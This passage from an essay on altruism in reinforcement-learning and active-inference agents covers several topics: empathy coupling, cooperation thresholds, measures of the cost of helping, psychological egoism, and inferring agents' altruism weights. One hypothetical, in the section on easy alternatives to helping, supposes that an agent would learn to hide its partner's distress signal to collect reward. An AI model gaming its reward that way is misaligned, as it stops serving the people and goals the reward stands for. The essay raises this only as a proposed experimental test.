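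The effect of a given coupling strength also depends on the task. An agent with λ = 0.5 keeps the food in the one-step task but walks the length of the corridor to give it away in the other task.

### Whether coupling is a relabelled social reward

Sanyal argues that his coupling is not "just a relabeled social reward bonus". First, the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state before planning starts, so the score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. Second, removing this influence stops the helping but leaves the rest of the planner unchanged.

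The second reason doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities, because deleting an ordinary bonus for the partner's welfare would also stop the helping and leave the rest of the planner unchanged.

The first reason is partly wrong on his own definitions. He implements B as the coupled distress itself, so the last term of the score is

−0.4B = −0.4 d_self − 0.4λ · d_other

The second part is a penalty on the partner's distress, the kind of term he set out to avoid, but its contribution is small. In the one-step task, eating scores 0.400 more than passing when there is no coupling, while passing scores 0.077 more than eating at λ = 0.95. Of that 0.477 change, B contributes 0.019, arousal 0.058 and valence 0.400.

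Valence also depends on coupled distress, but apparently not in simple proportion. If coupling only added a bonus proportional to λ, the advantage of passing would rise linearly with λ. A line through the two scores above crosses zero at λ = 0.80, but Sanyal found the crossing at 0.91. Something in the agent's internal computation makes the relationship nonlinear, perhaps the rule that keeps energy estimates between 0 and 1.

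Yoshida and Man's coupling is identical to a fixed bonus. Sanyal is right that his is not, but in the case he analyses, it affects the agent's choice as a fixed bonus would. Feeding the partner raises the agent's score because the partner's distress counts against it.

A better test would use a situation in which the possessor can't help. Suppose it has to choose between a short route near a hazard and a longer safe one, with no food anywhere and a starving partner out of reach. If both routes take equally long to simulate, a plain welfare bonus would add the same amount to each and so couldn't affect the choice. If the partner's distress disturbs the possessor's own regulation, the possessor might become more cautious, since the original controller links high arousal to avoidance. Sanyal doesn't report such an experiment.

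### A cooperation threshold in active inference agents

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate prediction from concern in agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that they expect to bring about preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. A quantity called expected free energy combines both aims, and lower is better. Each agent weighs its own against its partner's:

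G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

Ignoring uncertainty, G here is the expected payoff with its sign reversed. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 whatever weight λ it gives the partner's payoff, and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 therefore prefers to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

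The simulation results match this arithmetic. When partners were equally empathic, both cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.30, 53% at 0.40, 83% at 0.50 and 99% at 0.70. The rise is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness. In a separate calculation for agents that don't learn about their partners, Albarracin and colleagues found the point of indifference at 0.420 and the steepest rise in cooperation at 0.451.

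These weights are on a different scale from the earlier ones because here the weights on self and other add up to 1. On this scale, Yoshida and Man's 0.5 becomes 0.33, and Sanyal's 0.91 becomes 0.48. A weight that was high enough for sharing food would therefore be too low for reliable cooperation in this game. Yoshida and Man call the weight on the partner affective empathy, while Albarracin and colleagues call theirs empathic concern, a desire for another's well-being, and say they don't model shared feelings.

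One comparison tested whether prediction was enough, using agents with λ = 0, only some of which could learn about their partners. Neither kind achieved any mutual cooperation. When agents could learn about their partners and had λ = 0.6, both partners cooperated in 95% of rounds. But all the agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish player gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever the partner does. So, as in the corridor, better information could not change what a selfish agent should do.

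A selfish agent would have a reason to cooperate if it looked further ahead. Suppose its partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. If the agent cooperated last round, cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8 points over two rounds, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. A selfish agent that planned two rounds ahead and predicted its partner correctly should therefore cooperate now, and again in the next round for the same reason. Albarracin and colleagues report a related result for slightly empathic agents (λ = 0.3), which cooperated against tit-for-tat 47% of the time when they looked one round ahead and 95% when they looked two rounds ahead.

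The empathic agents were open to exploitation because they had no way to withdraw their concern. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round.

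## Measuring what the helper gives up

In Albarracin and colleagues' game, the exploited agent earned nothing while its partner, which always defected, earned 5 points a round. The most the agent could have earned against this partner was 1 point a round, by defecting as well. By cooperating, it gave up 1 point a round, not 5, and gained its partner 4. The scores alone don't show this loss, because it depends on what the helper could have earned by looking after itself.

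### The cost of a policy and of a single act

For a whole run, the cost of help is the helper's return under its best self-interested policy minus its return when it helps:

C = V_self(s₀) − V_help(s₀)

Both terms are expected discounted environment reward from the starting state s₀. For a single act a in state s, the cost is

c(s, a) = V_self(s) − Q_self(s, a)

where Q_self(s, a) is what the helper can expect if it does a now and follows its best self-interested policy from then on. Mao and colleagues had a spatial version of this in mind when they described help as costlier the further the tall agent strays from its optimal route. Neither cost can be negative. If feeding the partner happens to be the most profitable thing the helper can do, the cost is zero, however much food changes hands.

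The cost of a run is the discounted sum of the costs of the acts in it:

C = E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …]

This lets an experimenter separate the reward an agent gives up by helping from the reward it loses through mistakes. Suppose an agent earns 6 points less per run than it could, losing 4 at the steps where it feeds its partner and 2 by walking into walls. It gives up 4 points by helping, but comparing its return with the best it could earn would give 6.

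In a tiny world, a computer can calculate V_self exactly. In a larger one, the experimenter has to train a second agent on environment reward alone and use its return as an estimate. If that agent falls short of the best possible policy, the experiment will underestimate how much the helper gives up.

The formula also takes the other agents' policies as given. In Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, a group that cleans earns more than a group that doesn't. But each cleaner would earn still more by staying in the orchard while the others cleaned, and that difference is the cost of its cleaning. (What stays fixed is the others' policies, not their actions, so a partner that returns favours still returns them.)

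### Effort, lost opportunities, risk and resources

A helper can lose reward in four ways: through effort, by missing opportunities, by taking risks and by handing over resources. Sanyal's rule for updating an agent's energy shows most of them as separate terms:

new energy = old energy − upkeep − movement − hazard damage + food

The agent uses effort to move, risks hazard damage on a dangerous route, and can hand over food. It also gives up whatever else it could have done with the time, but this lost opportunity has no separate term.

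Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helper walks four extra steps at 0.01 energy each, runs a one-in-five risk of damage worth 0.10, and gives away a meal worth 0.25. In the same time it could have fetched another meal, also worth 0.25. The helper gives up 0.04 in effort, 0.02 in expected damage, 0.25 in the meal it gave away and 0.25 in the meal it didn't fetch, or 0.56 in all. Upkeep doesn't count because the agent incurs it whether or not it helps.

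Lost opportunity is easy to overlook because an act that deducts no points can still cause it. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents could knock one another out of an apple-gathering game for 25 steps. Doing so neither earned nor lost points directly, but an agent that chased and aimed at another had less time to collect apples. Similarly, crossing Mao's desert keeps the tall agent from eating.

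The total also leaves out differences that may matter to the helper. A 1% chance of losing 50 points lowers expected reward by the same amount as a certain loss of half a point. Treating them as equal is appropriate for an agent trained to maximise expected reward, but people often respond to them differently. An experimenter who wants to compare simulated agents with people should therefore vary one kind of loss at a time.

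### Costs in the food task and the corridor

Sanyal's two tasks show how much depends on the baseline. The table gives the energy of both agents at the end of each task.

| Task | Helper keeps food | Helper gives food | Cost of help | Partner without help | Partner with help | Benefit of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step food task | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Corridor | 0.745 | 0.605 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

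Sanyal's "self-cost" is the drop from the helper's starting energy of 0.55. In the food task, it was only 0.01. The partner also loses 0.01 when it does nothing and gets no food, so this drop is just the energy an agent uses in one step, not a result of helping. The measure counts this unavoidable loss but leaves out the meal the helper gave up.

For the same reason, self-cost can rise with the metabolic load even if the agent never helps anyone. It is more useful as a measure of danger. A helper that drops from 0.90 to 0.65 loses as much energy as one that drops from 0.30 to 0.05, but only the second ends up close to starvation.

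The helper gives up 0.14 in the corridor task, which is surprisingly low because a meal was worth 0.25 in the food task and here the helper also has to walk the length of the corridor. It delivers the food at step 9 of 18, so it may have had time to fetch a meal for itself afterwards. Or the agent that kept its food may have wasted part of it, since energy can't rise above 1.

The 0.14 may also underestimate how much energy the helper gives up. It comes from comparing the helper with an uncoupled agent that eats once and then idles. That agent's planner scores its internal state over the next ten steps, so a policy that aimed only for the highest final energy might have ended above 0.745.

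### When the helper gets something back

An act that lowers the helper's reward now may not lower it over a longer period. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma games of Weis and colleagues, cooperating in any one round earns fewer points than defecting, but a self-interested learner can still earn more overall if its cooperation leads the other player to cooperate later. *A brief review* lists this mechanism, called direct reciprocity, among several that researchers have applied to learning agents. Another is indirect reciprocity, where someone other than the recipient returns the help.

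Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated the second kind with 50 agents. In each encounter, a donor could give up 1 point to give a recipient 10. Other agents then judged the donor good or bad, and later donors could take this reputation into account. Under a rule called Stern Judging, a donor gets a good reputation for giving to an agent with a good reputation or refusing one with a bad reputation, and a bad reputation for doing the opposite. The agents learned to give at high rates under this rule.

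The agents were Q-learners, which keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of what each action is worth. An agent that received a gift credited the 10 points to the last action it had taken. A donation therefore earns back more than the point the donor gives up if it raises the donor's chance of receiving the next gift by more than about 0.1. If the reputation system achieves this, an agent that gives to a well-regarded agent loses nothing over the whole run, although it loses a point when it makes each gift. Under Stern Judging, giving to an agent with a bad reputation would be a real sacrifice, because the donor loses both the point and its own good reputation.

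The partner's survival can also benefit the helper. If a run ends when the partner dies, the best self-interested policy includes some feeding. Suppose one meal every 50 steps is enough to keep the partner alive, and the helper provides one every 20. Over 1,000 steps the helper gives 50 meals, but self-interest accounts for 20 of them, so only the other 30 are a sacrifice.

### One-shot encounters and anonymous partners

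Experimenters can test whether helping depends on expected repayment by removing the chance of it. If two players meet only once, the recipient can't return the favour. The helper must also be anonymous, because even a single encounter in public can earn it a reputation that leads others to reward it.

People sometimes help even in one-shot encounters. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that this is because most everyday encounters are repeated and people never needed to tell the difference. They argue that a selfish player could refuse at the first meeting and start cooperating only if there was a second, and that in experiments people distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely and unlikely to continue.

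For a trained agent, habit is the more plausible explanation. If helping paid off in training and the experimenter then switches off learning, the agent may still help in a single encounter because nothing in its inputs indicates that the encounter is the last. A better test is to train agents from scratch in single encounters with strangers, because repayment can't explain any helping they learn there.

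In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each of them had recently cleaned. In the other, the other players all looked alike and nobody could see how much each had cleaned. The identifiable groups cleaned significantly more and earned more.

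That fits a concern for reputation, but the identifiable groups also took turns cleaning more often, which statistically accounted for at least part of their advantage. Taking turns is harder without knowing who has just cleaned, so anonymity may have reduced cleaning by making coordination harder as well as by removing the reward for being seen. A more informative test would hide the helper from the others while leaving the helper's own view unchanged.

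Hughes and colleagues also trained agents that reproduced the difference between the two conditions. But these agents didn't have to discover the benefits of a good reputation, because their training reward included a large penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a small one for cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, the agents received corrupted information about how much each had cleaned, so they couldn't respond properly to the penalties.

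### Mistakes that look like sacrifice

An agent can also give up reward because it hasn't learned how to get it. In Perolat and colleagues' game, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. The agents began by acting randomly and gradually learned to head for the denser patches. Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes, and someone who saw only those episodes might have thought the agents were showing restraint. The agents then became so efficient at harvesting that they depleted the apples. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many as when they had acted randomly.

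Random actions can produce apparent gifts too. Many learning algorithms make the agent choose a random action some of the time, so that it keeps discovering what its actions do. If an agent with six actions acts randomly on 10% of steps, it performs each action by chance on one step in 60. In 600 steps next to its partner while holding food, it would pass the food about ten times without having learned anything about passing.

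Cooperation can last much longer than this if learners underestimate the value of defecting. Take two Q-learners that have settled on cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before of 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30. Suppose early bad luck left one learner's estimate for defecting at 20. Its first experimental defection yields a value of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new value, the estimate rises only to 21.2. It needs 18 such experiments before defecting looks better. If it defects on 5% of rounds, that takes about 360 rounds, even if its partner never stops cooperating. Until then, it gives up 2 points nearly every round because its estimate for defecting is too low.

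Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that such cooperation eventually breaks down if the learners have no memory of earlier rounds and keep exploring enough, though this can take a very long time. When both learners switch to defecting, they earn little, so their estimates for defecting fall and they go back to cooperating. Further exploration then raises their estimates for defecting again. The time to convergence grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, so helping that looks stable may occur only because the agents haven't finished learning.

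Memory matters here because an agent can't reward or punish a move it can't remember. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that learners with a memory of one round can sustain cooperation even though they never stop exploring. Their cooperation isn't necessarily a mistake, and since they can repay each other, it may not be a sacrifice either.

Researchers have had a similar argument about people. Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss the suggestion that people who contribute to a common fund in laboratory games are confused rather than generous. They note that many people also give money away in experiments with no game, where they only choose how much they and someone else receive. Giving artificial agents an equally simple choice would help distinguish helping from incompetence. Researchers could also test the helper alone. If it collects food efficiently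 when nobody needs help, incompetence is a poor explanation for what it gives up when somebody does.

### Whether a gain in training reward makes the agent selfish

Suppose an experimenter has ruled out repayment and mistakes, and the agent really does lose environment reward by helping. If its training reward includes its partner's reward with weight w, an act that costs the helper c and benefits the partner b changes the training reward by

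wb − c

A well-trained agent helps when this value is positive. One could argue that the agent is therefore selfish, because it acts to increase its own reward and helping does that. The usual definitions of altruism are open to this argument. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, for instance, defines altruism as an increase in one's own utility with another's payoff, so its altruists always gain something when others do.

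Psychological egoists make a similar claim about people. Joshua May's *Psychological Egoism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines egoism as the view that all our ultimate desires (the things we want for their own sake) concern our own benefit. In a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln stopped a coach to rescue some piglets from drowning, then insisted he had done it only for his own peace of mind.

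Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, rebuts two arguments for this conclusion. One starts from the fact that everyone acts on their own motives. That is trivially true, but it doesn't show that those motives are selfish, because whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose it is.

The other argument is that people feel satisfied when they get what they want, so satisfaction must be what they wanted. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. He adds that Lincoln could hardly have got peace of mind from saving the piglets if he hadn't cared what happened to them.

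This last reply, which goes back to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, defeats a bad argument for egoism but doesn't show that egoism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. They accept that pleasure in eating may require a desire for food, but argue that this desire could itself depend on a deeper desire for pleasure. In the same way, Lincoln may have cared about the piglets only because caring served his own comfort in the long run.

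An egoist can also define self-interest as getting what one wants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on egoism. If every desire counts, a person who wants to give away all their food acts in their own interest by doing so, and self-sacrifice becomes impossible by definition. The entry calls it more plausible to count only desires about oneself, which would exclude Lincoln's wish for the piglets' safety.

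Feinberg's point about ownership answers the simplest version of the charge against simulated agents, that they are selfish because they maximise their own reward. Training reward is the agent's "own" only in the sense that it is used to adjust that agent's policy. An agent trained to stack stones also maximises its own reward, though the stones do nothing for anyone's welfare. If maximising its own reward is enough to make an agent selfish, every reinforcement learner is selfish, and the word no longer distinguishes an agent that eats the food from one that gives it away.

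### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

A less trivial version of the charge is that the agent helps as a means of getting reward. For many agents this is doubtful, because reward changes their behavior only during training. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) describes how the gap between predicted and received reward changes an agent's inclinations to act, and suggests that these inclinations might then amount to wanting something even when no new reward arrives. Mao and colleagues' agents needed no reward signal during the test, so the tall agent would have carried the same fruit without it.

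Natural selection may have made people want water because thirst helped their ancestors reproduce, but people don't drink in order to reproduce. Similarly, past rewards can explain why an agent helps even if the agent is not seeking reward. This does not prove altruism, however, because a policy that no longer learns will keep all its habits, including pointless ones.

The philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1964 that learning theory might support egoism. If a person's concern for others fades once it stops bringing rewards such as food, then it depended on those rewards all along. An experimenter could test this on an agent by setting the weight on its partner's reward to zero and resuming training. Helping should fade, because it now only reduces the agent's reward. This would show what sustains helping under further training, but not what the helping is for. Eating would also fade if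 food stopped earning points, and nobody would conclude from this that the agent had been eating for the sake of something else.

Sanyal's planner gives the egoist a better case, because its partner's energy matters only through its effect on the planner's own predicted internal state. The planner resembles a person who helps to relieve their own distress. The psychologist Daniel Batson tested for this motive in people by giving them an easy way to leave. If people who feel strong empathy help only to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can leave easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments repeatedly contradicted this prediction, although critics think that other egoistic explanations survive.

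Giving simulated agents an easy alternative to helping would also be informative. In one version of Yoshida and Man's corridor, the possessor estimates its partner's energy from an outward expression, and this estimate enters its training reward. Suppose they added an action that hides the expression, and that the possessor estimated no energy shortfall while it was hidden. With the partner at −0.5, one meal would earn the possessor 4.5 points through the partner's term, but hiding the expression would earn it 12.5 for as long as the expression stayed hidden. A well-trained possessor would probably learn to hide it. In the version where the reward uses the partner's true energy, hiding the expression would earn nothing, so the possessor would have to go on feeding its partner. The added action could therefore distinguish an agent rewarded for its partner's true energy from one rewarded for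 its estimate, even though the two might behave identically in the original corridor.

### When a designer wrote the reward

The parallel with human egoism has limits, because nobody wrote down what people ultimately want. With an agent, anyone can read the training reward and see whether it includes the partner's outcome. But the reward shows the designer's goal, which may differ from the agent's. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes goals that are the subjective desire of an agent from goals that are the objective desire of its designer.

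The designer also decides what counts as the agent's own interest, whereas a person who gives away food goes hungry however their interests are defined. A simulated parent that earns points only when its child eats, as in the Daycare competition, gives up no environment reward by feeding the child. If the designer had instead rewarded the parent for its own meals and put the child's meals into an added term, the same behaviour would count as a sacrifice. Measuring the sacrifice in energy is less arbitrary, at least when an agent that runs low can no longer move, because the loss then affects what the agent can do.

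Helping isn't necessarily fake because somebody else instilled it. Feinberg accepts that parents probably can't teach children to be good without rewards and punishments, and he considers the teaching successful if the children go on to do right for its own sake. But a parent can't set the exact rate at which a child will trade its own comfort for someone else's. A designer who sets w to 0.5 has already decided that the agent should help whenever it would lose less than half of what the recipient would gain. If the agent then does so in the situations it trained on, measuring what it gives up mostly recovers the value that the designer chose.

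The size of the added reward isn't a reliable guide to its influence. By the end of training, the reputation penalties in Hughes and colleagues' agents were tiny compared with the reward from apples. The researchers suggest that the penalties worked mainly by steering the agents towards cleaning early on, so that the group could discover how much reward cleaning brought.

The helper's own interest is hardest to define when agents share all their rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training a team of AI agents with a collective reward that counts teammates' progress as much as an agent's own. The agents planned and offered to help more often as training went on. In one case, an agent found that a betting model was missing from the shared workspace and messaged the teammate building it to offer help. Making an offer takes only a message, and because the reward counts everyone's progress equally,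 it doesn't show what an agent loses by following through. One way to measure that loss would be to give the agent its own task and compare its progress when a teammate needs help with its progress when none does.

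## Inferring how much an agent values others

An experimenter who wrote the training reward can look up how much weight the helper gives its partner. Anyone else has to infer the weight from what the helper does. Most attempts start from a linear model, in which an agent maximises

own reward + λ × other's reward

where λ is the weight on others. Psychologists use the same model for people, and Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, apply it to choices about money. Someone with λ = 0 ignores the other person, someone with λ = 1 counts the other's gains as much as their own, and someone with a negative λ would give something up to do the other harm.

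### What a single choice implies

Suppose an agent can give another a benefit B by giving up C, and λ is the weight it places on the other's benefit. Helping changes the quantity it maximises by λB − C, so λ must be above C/B if it helps and below C/B if it refuses. At exactly C/B, it is indifferent. In an example from Qi and colleagues, Alice can keep $5 or let Bob have $10. Her weight on Bob is above 0.5 if she lets him have the $10 and below 0.5 if she keeps the $5.

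A single choice leaves a wide range of possible values for λ, but a series of choices can narrow it. Suppose an observer knows that λ is between 0 and 1, and each time offers the agent a choice whose C/B is at the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Choice | C | B | C/B | Decision | Remaining range for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | Helps | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | Refuses | 0.5 to 0.75 |
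| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.625 | Helps | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Psychologists more often fix the list of choices in advance. Qi and colleagues calculate that if λ could be anywhere from −2 to 3, finding it to within 0.5 takes 9 fixed choices, and finding it to within 0.1 takes 49. Picking each choice to halve the remaining range would take only 4 and 6. However, one careless answer would then rule out the true value for good, whereas with a fixed list the observer can at least tell from inconsistent answers that the person is choosing somewhat randomly.

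Qi and colleagues' own solution is a slider on which each further step gives the other person the same extra amount but takes more and more from the chooser. At position x, the chooser has given up ax² and the other has gained 2ax, where a sets the stakes. A chooser who gives the other's gains a weight of λ relative to their own does best by stopping at x = λ. With a = 10, someone who stops at 0.5 has given up 2.5 so that the other could gain 10. Their weight is 0.5, because at that point they are giving up 0.5 for each extra unit the other gains. Dividing the total given up by the total gained would underestimate the weight as 0.25. An experimenter could give a simulated helper a similar choice by letting it decide how much food to pass.

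### What the observer has to know

The C/B bound is only as accurate as the observer's figures for C and B. For example, an observer who counted only energy in Sanyal's one-step food task would slightly overestimate the weight needed for a pass, partly because the agent's score also included arousal.

How much a helper gives up may also depend on how much it has. In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues (2026) showed 129 people hypothetical gifts from someone who had started with either $20 or $100. When participants couldn't see which, they rated a giver of $25 as caring less about them than a giver of $20. This is reasonable, because a gift of $25 means the giver had $100 and kept $75, while $20 might have been everything the giver had. Similarly, in Yoshida and Man's corridor, food is worth more to the possessor when the possessor's energy is low, so an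 observer who can't see that energy can't tell how much the possessor gives up by passing the food.

The total amount of help is a poor guide to the weight. In *Rational inferences about social valuation*, Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023) used partners who each kept $60 in total over two choices, when the participant could have had $35 in total. One partner took $1 when the participant could have had $35, which implies a weight below about 0.03. A partner who twice kept $30, when the participant could have had $17 and then $18, would have the same totals, but those choices would imply only that the weight is below 1.67. The 200 participants, who knew that the partners were computer-generated, predicted further choices much as an ideal statistical observer would. They were also angrier at partners whose choices implied a lower weight, even when the totals were equal.

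A single number may not be enough to describe how much an agent values others. In Levine's (1998) *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, the weight a player puts on an opponent's payoff depends on how much weight the player thinks the opponent puts on the player's own. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences*, used separate weights for when a person is ahead and when they are behind. With a one-sided penalty like the one in Mao and colleagues' experiment, it is hard to infer from an agent's choices when it is ahead what it would do when behind.

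### Valuing the partner or liking to pass

An agent may pass food because it values its partner's reward or because it likes passing food. If passing is worth p to it for its own sake, it passes when

p + λB > C

With B = 4, an agent with λ = 0.5 and p = 0 passes food at any cost below 2, and so does an agent with λ = 0 and p = 2. Raising the cost, as Mao and colleagues did, therefore cannot distinguish them, but reducing the benefit can. If the partner is already full and B falls to zero, the first agent stops passing food and the second continues.

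But an agent might have a taste for passing food to a hungry partner. Such an agent would pass the reduced-benefit test while giving no weight to the partner's reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest changing the partner instead. Suppose an agent passes apples to a partner that likes apples. If it switches to pears when its new partner likes only pears, a taste for passing apples can't explain the switch.

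### What one group cannot reveal

Villin and Dimitrakakis use inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In a group of n agents, they write agent i's full reward as

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' r)

where r_i is the agent's intrinsic reward, which includes any liking for particular actions. The division by n − 1 makes λ_i the weight on the average of the others. They call the range of possible values the altruism scale, after a 1966 paper by Jack Sawyer. If every agent is at −1, the game is zero-sum, and if every agent is at n − 1, they all have the same reward.

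The agents are more likely to choose better actions. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return the agent can expect after it and β sets how consistently the agent chooses better actions. An observer can therefore use an agent's choices to infer how much more it values one action than another. If an agent with β = 1 passes food 88% of the time and eats it 12% of the time, passing must be worth about 2 points more to it than eating, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The observer can't tell from these percentages where the 2 points come from.

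Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous when the observer sees only one group, even if the observer knows every λ. In the simplest case, a selfish agent, we can assign an arbitrary number φ(s) to each state s and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and φ is 10 while the agent holds food and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 9 by picking food up and loses 10 by letting it go one step later, which is a loss of 9 after discounting. The added rewards therefore total zero, and they would also total zero if the agent held the food for longer. An agent that is rewarded for picking up food and penalized for letting it go can therefore behave exactly like one that is indifferent to both.

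If λ is unknown too, we also cannot tell an agent that values a selfish partner's reward from a selfish agent that happens to like the states in which that partner does well, because the two behave identically.

### What several groups add

Changing the partner helps because the partner's behaviour affects what happens after each of the agent's actions. Additions to the reward that cancel with one partner usually don't cancel with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem requires one more agent than each game has players, and the observer must see every agent in two groups where the consequences of its actions differ enough. The observer can then determine each λ exactly, and each intrinsic reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. For a two-player game, watching three agents in all three pairs can be enough.

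The proof shows that if the observer has one agent's weight wrong, changing the other estimates can't hide the error. With two sufficiently different groups, the observer can shift the value the agent puts on future states only by a constant, which isn't enough to compensate. Changing the agent's intrinsic reward also fails, because it would have to make up for one partner's reward in the first group and another's in the second. If the observer rescaled the partners' rewards instead, those rewards would no longer explain the partners' own behaviour.

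The proof assumes that the partners' rewards vary from state to state. If a partner's reward were the same in every state, no behaviour towards it could show how much anyone valued it. A more serious restriction is that each agent must give the same weight to every partner. People don't do this, and Quillien and colleagues give the example of someone who might drive a friend to the airport at 6 am but not an acquaintance. If an agent's weight changes with its partner, comparing groups to infer that weight could mislead the observer. The agents must also know one another's intrinsic rewards, because otherwise they would change their behaviour as they learned those rewards.

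### Two ways to estimate the weights

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of how the agents behave. Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods for limited recordings of that behavior. Both start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rewards and weights, and update it using the recordings.

The direct reward posterior, or DRP, takes a candidate set of rewards and weights, computes how the agents would play if that set were correct, and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be. This computation is slow, and the agents' play may have more than one equilibrium when they choose consistently enough, although the paper treats the equilibrium as unique.

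The policy-oriented reward posterior, or PORP, first estimates each agent's policy from its actions. It then gives higher probability to rewards under which those policies would be close to optimal. One version, QIG, measures the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best policy. The other, PSG, is quicker to compute and compares each policy with the noisy response predicted from the agent's expected returns. PORP doesn't assume exact equilibrium play, but it still assumes that agents are fairly good at getting what they want, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present it as free of a rationality assumption.

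They tested both methods on random three-player games with 512 states, using 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. The recordings either came from one group of three or were divided among all four groups that four agents can form. Two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, used one group. An error of 1 is what random guessing would give. (The published reward errors carry an extra factor of 1,000 whose meaning is unclear, so only comparisons between them are safe.)

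| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group | Reward error, four groups | Reward error, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.065 | 0.474 |
| PORP with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 | 0.338 | 1.003 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | – | 1.526 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 | – | 1.555 |

With several groups, the best method's altruism error fell by more than 90%. However, the errors are squared, and the true weights ranged from −5 to 5. If random guessing means a uniform draw from that range, an error of 0.024 means the estimate is off by about 0.6. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very altruistic agent from a very hostile one, but not a selfish agent from one that gives its partners half the weight it gives itself.

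DRP did almost as well with one group as with four, despite the proof that one group is not enough, probably because of its prior. Many rewards fit the recordings equally well, but the prior gives more weight to those close to a neutral value. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior over rewards nearly uniform in another test, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. DRP was less reliable in four-player games, where seeing as few as five groups made the estimates much more accurate.

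### Kitchen partners with a chosen level of altruism

The second test used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. The first chef earned a point for delivering soup, the second for cooking it, and the third for doing either. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with weights on each other between −0.25 and 0. After inferring what the chefs wanted, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner and chose its weight on the other chef themselves.

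| Method | Altruism error | Reward error | Policy error | Error in the chef's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

The last two columns compare the AI partner with one built from the chefs' true rewards. With three pairs, the two partners were nearly the same at every level of altruism, although the method had observed only unhelpful chefs. With MAMQL, making the AI partner more altruistic didn't make the other chef better off and sometimes made it worse off, because the partner promoted things the chef didn't want.

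The altruism estimates were less accurate than 0.008 suggests. By the same kind of calculation as before, they were off by roughly 0.3, more than the full range of the chefs' true weights. Guessing −0.125 for every chef would have been more accurate. The method succeeded in the kitchen by inferring what the chefs wanted rather than how much they cared about one another.

In both tests, the recorded agents followed the assumed model exactly, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on people, or on trained agents that fall short of equilibrium.

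### Another agent's reward within one's own

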